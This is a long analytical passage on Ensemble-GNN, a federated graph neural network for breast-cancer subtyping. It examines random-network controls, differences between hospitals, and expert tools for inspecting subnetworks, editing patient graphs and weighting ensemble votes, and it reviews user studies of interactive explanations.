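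Hryhorii Chereda and Tim Beißbarth, who co-wrote the Ensemble-GNN paper, had already helped to run such a test. In *Text mining-based word representations for biomedical data analysis and protein-protein interaction networks*, Alachram, Chereda and colleagues (2021) trained a GNN with ChebNet's type of filter to predict the spread of breast cancer in the same 969 patients. Its accuracy was 76.1 percent with the real protein network and 75.7 percent with a network that linked each of the 6,888 genes to eight others at random. The standard errors were 1.3 and 1.0 points, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. A random forest, which Chereda and colleagues had tested on the same patients, scored 74.2 percent. Any advantage the GNN had over the forest therefore did not depend on real interactions.

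Alachram and colleagues obtained similar results when they distinguished liver, lung and prostate tumours from normal tissue. They took a gene network derived from medical abstracts and shuffled the genes among its nodes, which preserved its shape but made its links meaningless. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. They suggest this is because most genes in such networks are within seven steps of each other, which is as far as the model's filters reached, so each filter could cover most of the network however it was wired. Ensemble-GNN's ChebNet reaches nine steps by default.

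Some of their results favour real interactions. The GNN predicted which colorectal cancers would respond to FOLFOX chemotherapy with 77 percent accuracy when it used the protein network, and 59 percent when it used a random network with random link weights. The random forest was 72 percent accurate. But this dataset had only 82 patients, and the standard errors were three to four percentage points. The GNN also did much worse with the random network on prostate cancer, but it had failed to train properly on some divisions of that dataset.

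Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues (2021) raise a related problem in *On the limits of active module identification*. Active module identification means searching a protein network for connected groups of proteins whose genes behave unusually in a disease, which is close to what GNN-SubNet does. The researchers ran widely used methods on real networks and on random networks in which each protein kept its number of partners. One way to build such a random network is to repeatedly take two links, A–B and C–D, and swap their ends to make A–D and C–B. The benchmark covered eight algorithms, according to ACGT's *September 2021* (2021), a news item from the laboratory behind one of them.

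Only that laboratory's method, DOMINO, found modules that made more biological sense on the real networks than on the random ones. Lazareva and colleagues conclude that the other methods "mainly learn from the node degrees", meaning the number of partners each protein has. That number is a poor guide to disease because scientists have looked harder for the partners of well-known proteins. A method that favours well-connected proteins will therefore tend to rediscover well-studied genes, and its results will look plausible when checked against the literature.

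The benchmark appeared before GNN-SubNet and measured the biological meaning of modules rather than how well they classify patients. It is therefore less relevant to the score of 0.90 than to the claim that Ensemble-GNN's subnetworks reveal something about the disease. Pfeifer and colleagues could test both the score and the claim by running their software on a network with swapped links. If the ensemble of GINs still scored about 0.86, its improvement over the single GIN would come from using small groups of genes, whether or not their proteins interact.

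More recent evidence suggests otherwise. Xue, Mostafa and colleagues (2026) present the Graph-in-Graph method in *Knowledge Graph modulated Deep Learning for Limited-Sample Clinical Data Analysis*. It classified 32 types of cancer with 92 percent accuracy, while the best conventional GNN they tested reached 63 percent. Accuracy fell when they replaced the real biological pathways with random graphs, including ones that preserved each gene's number of partners.

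Their result may not apply to Ensemble-GNN, because Graph-in-Graph builds a different graph for each patient. It uses the patient's gene expression to choose which known pathways to include, so the graph's connections contain information about the patient that randomising them destroys. In Ensemble-GNN, the connections are the same for every patient. The two findings are compatible if biological networks help mainly when a model can adapt them to the individual.

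### Hospitals whose data differ

Pfeifer and colleagues created the three clients by randomly dividing one dataset, so all three had similar patients and similarly processed measurements. Real hospitals differ more: one may treat older patients or more advanced cancers than another, and differences in laboratory equipment and procedures also alter the measurements (batch effects). Pfeifer and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the federated model can compensate for such differences.

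Voting could even reduce accuracy for a hospital whose data differ from the others'. If one hospital's laboratory equipment gives higher readings for many genes, models from the other two hospitals might misclassify its patients in the same way and outvote its own models, which were trained on the higher readings. Pfeifer and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques that adapt a shared model to a particular client, but Ensemble-GNN does not yet include them.

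Kabgere and Shylaja (2026) give some idea of how large the problem can be. In *A Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Learning Framework for Graph Neural Networks*, they simulated twelve deliberately dissimilar hospitals. When they combined the hospitals' updates by ordinary averaging, accuracy ranged from 0.57 on one type of graph to 0.95 on another. In a separate experiment, average accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.38 as they made the mix of classes at each hospital more uneven. Their own method, which gives less weight to updates that conflict with the majority, raised the 0.38 only to 0.41.

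The "hospitals" in that study held citation, shopping and co-authorship networks, and Kabgere and Shylaja acknowledge that they still need to validate the method on clinical data. Ensemble-GNN also never averages its models, so it avoids one of the problems they describe, in which conflicting updates cancel out when a server averages them. An uneven mix of classes could still affect it. A hospital with hardly any luminal A patients would train models that rarely predict luminal A, and those models' votes would carry full weight at every hospital.

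Federated GNNs have done better in medical tests. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability*, a 2026 paper, reports a Dice score of 0.60 for the federated model and 0.59 for one trained on pooled data. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and real tumours, from 0 to 1. The federated model kept improving throughout training, unlike models that clients trained alone. It needed 600 rounds of communication, while Ensemble-GNN needs one exchange.

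Farahani and Kumar (2025) also combine federated learning, ensembles and GNNs in *FELGNN-DP*. They report 85 percent accuracy in predicting Alzheimer's disease on a standard dataset, about 12 percent better than earlier methods. Their system selects the most informative and representative clients. This could keep poor models out of the ensemble, but could also exclude the hospital with the most unusual patients.

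*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), which tested simpler models, suggests that hospitals with the weakest local models gain the most. It reports a correlation of −0.74 between local performance and improvement. This correlation is partly a statistical artefact, because a centre whose local score is low by chance will show a larger improvement. The pattern still fits the breast cancer results, where the weaker GINs gained more than the ChebNets.

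A small hospital cannot count on the gains that Pfeifer and colleagues measured with their three similar clients, because simulations can be misleading about how much small sites benefit. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports on models that predict which people with HIV will die within a year. When the researchers simulated sites with similar patients, smaller sites generally gained more from federated learning than larger ones. That pattern disappeared with the real sites.

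*Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a federated random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts how long patients will live, for breast cancer data from dissimilar institutions. The paper found this method robust to differences between clients and stable across them. It did not compare the method with a GNN, but its finding makes the lack of a federated forest in the evaluation of Ensemble-GNN a more serious gap.

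## What experts can change in the model

An accuracy score does not show whether a model relies on signs of the disease or on an accident of how a hospital collected its data. An expert who knows what the proteins in a subnetwork do might notice the difference. The system in the CD-MAKE 2023 paper includes a role for such experts, and two follow-up papers from 2024 describe tools for that role. Experts can inspect a subnetwork without changing the model. They can also edit a patient's graph, which changes the data, or change how much each ensemble member's vote counts, which can alter the prediction for any patient.

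### What the CD-MAKE paper reports as built

According to the paper's abstract in the conference volume *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* (2023), the protein network supplies domain knowledge, meaning facts already known before the model was trained. Experts "analyze and manipulate" the detected disease subnetworks through a user interface.

Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues say they developed the ensemble and the interface. They are more tentative about the next step, in which experts would change the datasets to create counterfactuals, altered versions of an input that show whether and how the prediction changes. They write that the altered datasets "could" change the local models and, through them, the federated model, which would combine the knowledge of experts at several hospitals.

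They planned this work in 2021 and report that most of it was usable by the time of writing. They conclude that it is feasible, meaning that such a system can run. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, mentions no trial with doctors, and refers to lessons learned during the project without listing them.

### Inspecting a subnetwork

Hausleitner, Mueller, Holzinger and Pfeifer (2024) turned Ensemble-GNN into an application for the FeatureCloud platform, described in *Collaborative weighting in federated graph neural networks for disease classification*. An expert opens the application in a web browser and sees a list of ensemble members, each with its genes and its accuracy. Clicking on a member opens a drawing of its subnetwork, in which larger nodes and thicker edges mark the proteins and interactions that mattered more to the classification. A table lists these importance scores.

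According to the paper, hospitals share the trained model and the topology of every ensemble member, meaning its proteins and the links between them. An expert in one hospital can therefore inspect the subnetworks that all the others found.

An expert who examines a subnetwork could discover that the model has learned the wrong thing. A kidney specialist, for example, might see from the gene names that a subnetwork from GNN-SubNet's kidney cancer data identifies kidney tissue rather than cancer. However, subnetworks can change between runs of the software, so the expert may be examining one of several equally good results.

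### Editing a patient's graph

*CLARUS* (Metsch, Saranti and colleagues, 2024) presents a web platform for making counterfactuals by hand. The platform displays a patient's network with importance scores from methods such as GNNExplainer. An expert can change that network, then get a new prediction from the GNN or retrain the whole GNN on the changed graphs.

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* defines the goal formally. For a graph G and a trained model Φ, a counterfactual is a graph G′ that differs from G as little as possible, remains plausible, and satisfies

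Φ(G′) ≠ Φ(G)

Many programs search for counterfactual graphs automatically, but older ones could only remove edges. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network of drug interactions to show why adding edges matters too. Such networks are incomplete because testing every drug combination would be expensive and could harm patients. If a link is added between two drugs, the classifier might predict a higher risk of a hypersensitivity reaction. Protein networks have similar gaps, and an expert may know of an interaction that the database lacks.

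CLARUS lets users add and delete nodes and edges. According to the instructions on its website, users can only choose from preselected datasets and cannot change a node's values once they have added it. The developers call the platform a prototype in the abstract of *CLARUS*.

When an expert deletes a link, the GIN rule no longer adds that neighbour's value. In the earlier example, a protein with the value 2 had neighbours with the values 1 and 4, so the layer's small neural network received 7. If an expert deletes the link to the neighbour with the value 4, the network receives 3. If the patient's predicted subtype then changes, the prediction depended on that link. But the GNN learned which measurements accompany a diagnosis, not what causes it, so the change doesn't show that blocking the interaction in the patient's body would change the tumour.

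Edits of this kind don't suit Ensemble-GNN very well. All its patients share one network, so its models are never trained on a patient whose network is missing a link and may respond erratically to one. Deleting a protein would leave a ChebNet with too few inputs for its fully connected layer. Changing a measurement would be safer than changing the network's structure.

Another problem with retraining is that every edited graph needs a diagnosis. Suppose an expert deletes links from a luminal A patient's graph until the model predicts "other". If the expert labels the new graph "other", retraining mostly reinforces the model's existing prediction. If the expert keeps the label "luminal A", retraining teaches the model to predict luminal A without those links, which adds new information if the expert is right but introduces an error otherwise. In a federation, the hospital would then share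 the retrained models but keep the edited graphs, so experts elsewhere could not check the edits.

*SLInterpreter* (2024) describes a system in which experts refine the biological knowledge graph that a GNN uses to predict synthetic lethality. Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell survives the loss of either one but dies if it loses both. The developers interviewed experts, who wanted a clear summary of the training data and predictions, and a record of how their changes affected the data and the model's performance.

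### Weighting the votes

Changing the weights needs no retraining. Hausleitner and colleagues let experts choose them, and their application works as follows:

1. Each hospital divides its patients into training, validation and test sets, trains its ensemble and sends the models to the coordinator without any patient data.
2. The coordinator waits for all the hospitals, joins their ensembles into one global model and sends it back to everyone.
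3. Each hospital tests the global model on its own validation and test patients. If nobody has switched on the interface, the process ends here.
4. Every ensemble member starts with a weight of 1. An expert can change the weights of the local or the global model, and the software recalculates the model's performance after each change.
5. The expert sends a list of weights for the global model to the coordinator, which averages the lists from all hospitals and fills any gaps with 1.
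6. The coordinator returns the averages. Experts can apply them to the global model, adjust them and start another round.

If expert e gives member m the weight wₑₘ and there are E experts, the average weight and the score of class c are

w̄ₘ = (1/E) · Σₑ wₑₘ  and  score(c) = Σₘ w̄ₘ · 1[m votes for c]

and the class with the highest score wins.

In the earlier example, five members voted three to two that a patient's breast cancer was luminal A. Suppose three experts now weight those members:

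| Ensemble member | Vote | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | luminal A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | luminal A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | luminal A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | other | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C1 | other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

"Other" now wins by 3.33 to 3, so the prediction has changed even though the models and the patient are the same. The new weights also apply to all later patients, so experts should base them on what a subnetwork's proteins do in general rather than on this one patient.

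In this example, two of the three experts chose weights that favour "other", but one expert could have produced the same result alone. If experts 1 and 3 had left every weight at 1 and expert 2 had given B2 a weight of 5, the result would again have been 3.33 to 3. Hausleitner and colleagues do not state an upper limit for the weights. Without one, a single expert could decide almost every prediction by entering a large enough number.

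An expert who wants to reduce a member's influence has much less power. Suppose ten hospitals take part and one expert recognises that a member's subnetwork reflects a laboratory error. That expert gives the member a weight of 0, but the other nine have not noticed the error and leave its weight at 1. The average weight is 0.9, so the faulty member keeps 90% of its vote. The method dilutes knowledge that only one expert has, although such knowledge is a good reason to consult several experts.

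Hospitals can also change the global model's weights for their own use without sharing them. If a hospital's patients or equipment differ from the others' and the other hospitals' models outvote its own, its expert can raise the weights of the local members and check the result on local patients. The benefit disappears if every hospital shares such weights. For example, if each of three hospitals gives its own members a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1, every member's average weight is 1.33, so the result is the same as with no weights.

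### When experts disagree

Suppose one expert considers a subnetwork meaningless and gives it a weight of 0, while another considers it especially important and gives it a weight of 2. The average is 1, the same as if neither expert had looked at it. Since the coordinator sends back only the averages, neither expert learns that the other disagreed.

Hausleitner and colleagues expect the weights to converge to a "collaborative consensus voting". The hospitals' weights do converge, because all the experts have identical lists once they apply the averages. But the software gives them no way to explain their choices to each other, so identical weights don't necessarily mean that anyone has changed their mind. Reporting the spread along with the average would at least reveal disagreement. Weights of 0 and 2 have the same average as two weights of 1, but their standard deviation is 1 instead of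 0.

The right response depends on why the experts disagree. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that researchers should separate meaningful differences between people's labels for training data from plain errors. The same distinction applies to weights. Two oncologists may disagree about a subnetwork because it is more informative for one hospital's patients, in which case each hospital should keep its own weight instead of using an average. If one of them has confused two genes with similar names, other hospitals should disregard that oncologist's weight rather than include it in an average.

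*On the disagreement problem in Human-in-the-Loop federated machine learning* (Huelser, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which Holzinger co-authored, presents a framework for dealing with uneven expertise. The framework constantly measures the quality of each expert's input and requests labels from people only when it needs them. It reduced the cost of labelling in a test on image classification. The paper acknowledges the same EU grant as the 2023 papers.

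This would be hard to transfer to Ensemble-GNN. Experts who label the same image can compare their answers, and often someone can establish the right one, but nobody knows the correct weight for a group of 38 proteins. The software could rate experts by how much their weights improve accuracy, but that would reward those who follow the scores most closely and penalise anyone who rightly distrusts a subnetwork that scores well.

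### Whether experts improve the model

Hausleitner and colleagues argue that experts add knowledge the training data may lack, and that this "can significantly enhance the model's predictive accuracy and reliability". Their paper describes the software and its interface. It does not compare accuracy before and after experts changed the weights, and it reports no study of people using the system.

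Their argument is plausible for small datasets. A model trained on a few hundred patients cannot learn everything that biologists know about 8,469 genes. An expert might know things that no amount of training on one hospital's data would reveal, such as that a gene's activity depends on how long a sample was kept before freezing, or that a drug common in that hospital affects a whole subnetwork.

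However, experts can be biased towards what they know. An expert who judges subnetworks by their "biological relevance" may favour those with well-known genes, as did the algorithms that Lazareva and colleagues tested.

The interface may also encourage overfitting, because it displays a new validation score after every change. Suppose a hospital has 50 validation patients and the model's true accuracy is 85 percent. The measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If an expert tried 20 equally good sets of weights and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 94 percent. In practice the scores would vary together, because every set uses the same models and patients, so the illusory gain would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of attempts.

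The validation set, which Hausleitner and colleagues call "independent", stops being independent once someone uses it to choose weights. The application also has a test set, but it shows the test scores on the same screen. If experts also consider those scores when choosing weights, the hospital has no unused patient data left for evaluating the final model.

An expert who only searches for the highest score is doing what a computer could do faster. Expert knowledge matters most when it contradicts the score. For example, a subnetwork that recognises kidney tissue instead of cancer will do well on validation patients from the same dataset, because tissue type also predicts the diagnosis in those patients. Removing its vote would lower the validation score but might improve predictions for patients elsewhere. To avoid being influenced by the scores, experts could record the weights they would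 give the subnetworks before seeing any scores. The hospital could then test those weights once, preferably on patients from another hospital.

Experiments with other interactive systems have had mixed results. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In a game that Holzinger and colleagues reported in 2019, people and an algorithm did better together when players could directly control the algorithm. In another study, people with interactive explanations did not outperform the AI working alone, though they rated its help more highly for some models. Kölmel and colleagues note that many such studies gave the interactive group more information than the comparison group, so control itself may not have caused the benefits.

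They designed their own experiment, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), to avoid this. They asked 64 students of technical subjects to work out how a classifier used five features, labelled only with letters. Only three of the features influenced the outcome. For 30 minutes, participants generated counterfactuals for ten data points. Settings determined how readily each feature could vary. One group had fixed settings, the computer changed them randomly for a second group, and a third group controlled them with sliders.

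| Settings | Tested understanding (out of 10) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.73 | 4.27 | 10.09 | 9.27 |
| Random | 7.67 | 3.52 | 12.43 | 7.90 |
| User-controlled | 7.43 | 3.05 | 14.61 | 12.76 |

The group with sliders explored about twice as much as the group with fixed settings and found the task more demanding and frustrating, but did no better when tested on their understanding of the classifier. The differences in scores were well within what chance would produce, although with about 21 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

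These results are better evidence about the controls than about expertise. Kölmel and colleagues removed all meaning from the features so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, but an oncologist would use prior knowledge to assess a list of genes. The students also had to understand a model, not improve it. The experiment still weakens the assumption that people learn more about a model when they have more ways to manipulate it. CLARUS and the weighting application have more complicated controls than five sliders, and a doctor would have to learn them alongside other work.

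In *Let Me Think!* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tested a system for diagnosing orthopaedic X-rays that gave users evidence for and against the AI's advice. It showed them two similar cases in which the AI had given the same advice, once correctly and once wrongly. The more experienced users valued the system highly, but it did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. So even if doctors liked an interface for Ensemble-GNN, that would not be enough to show that it improves diagnoses.
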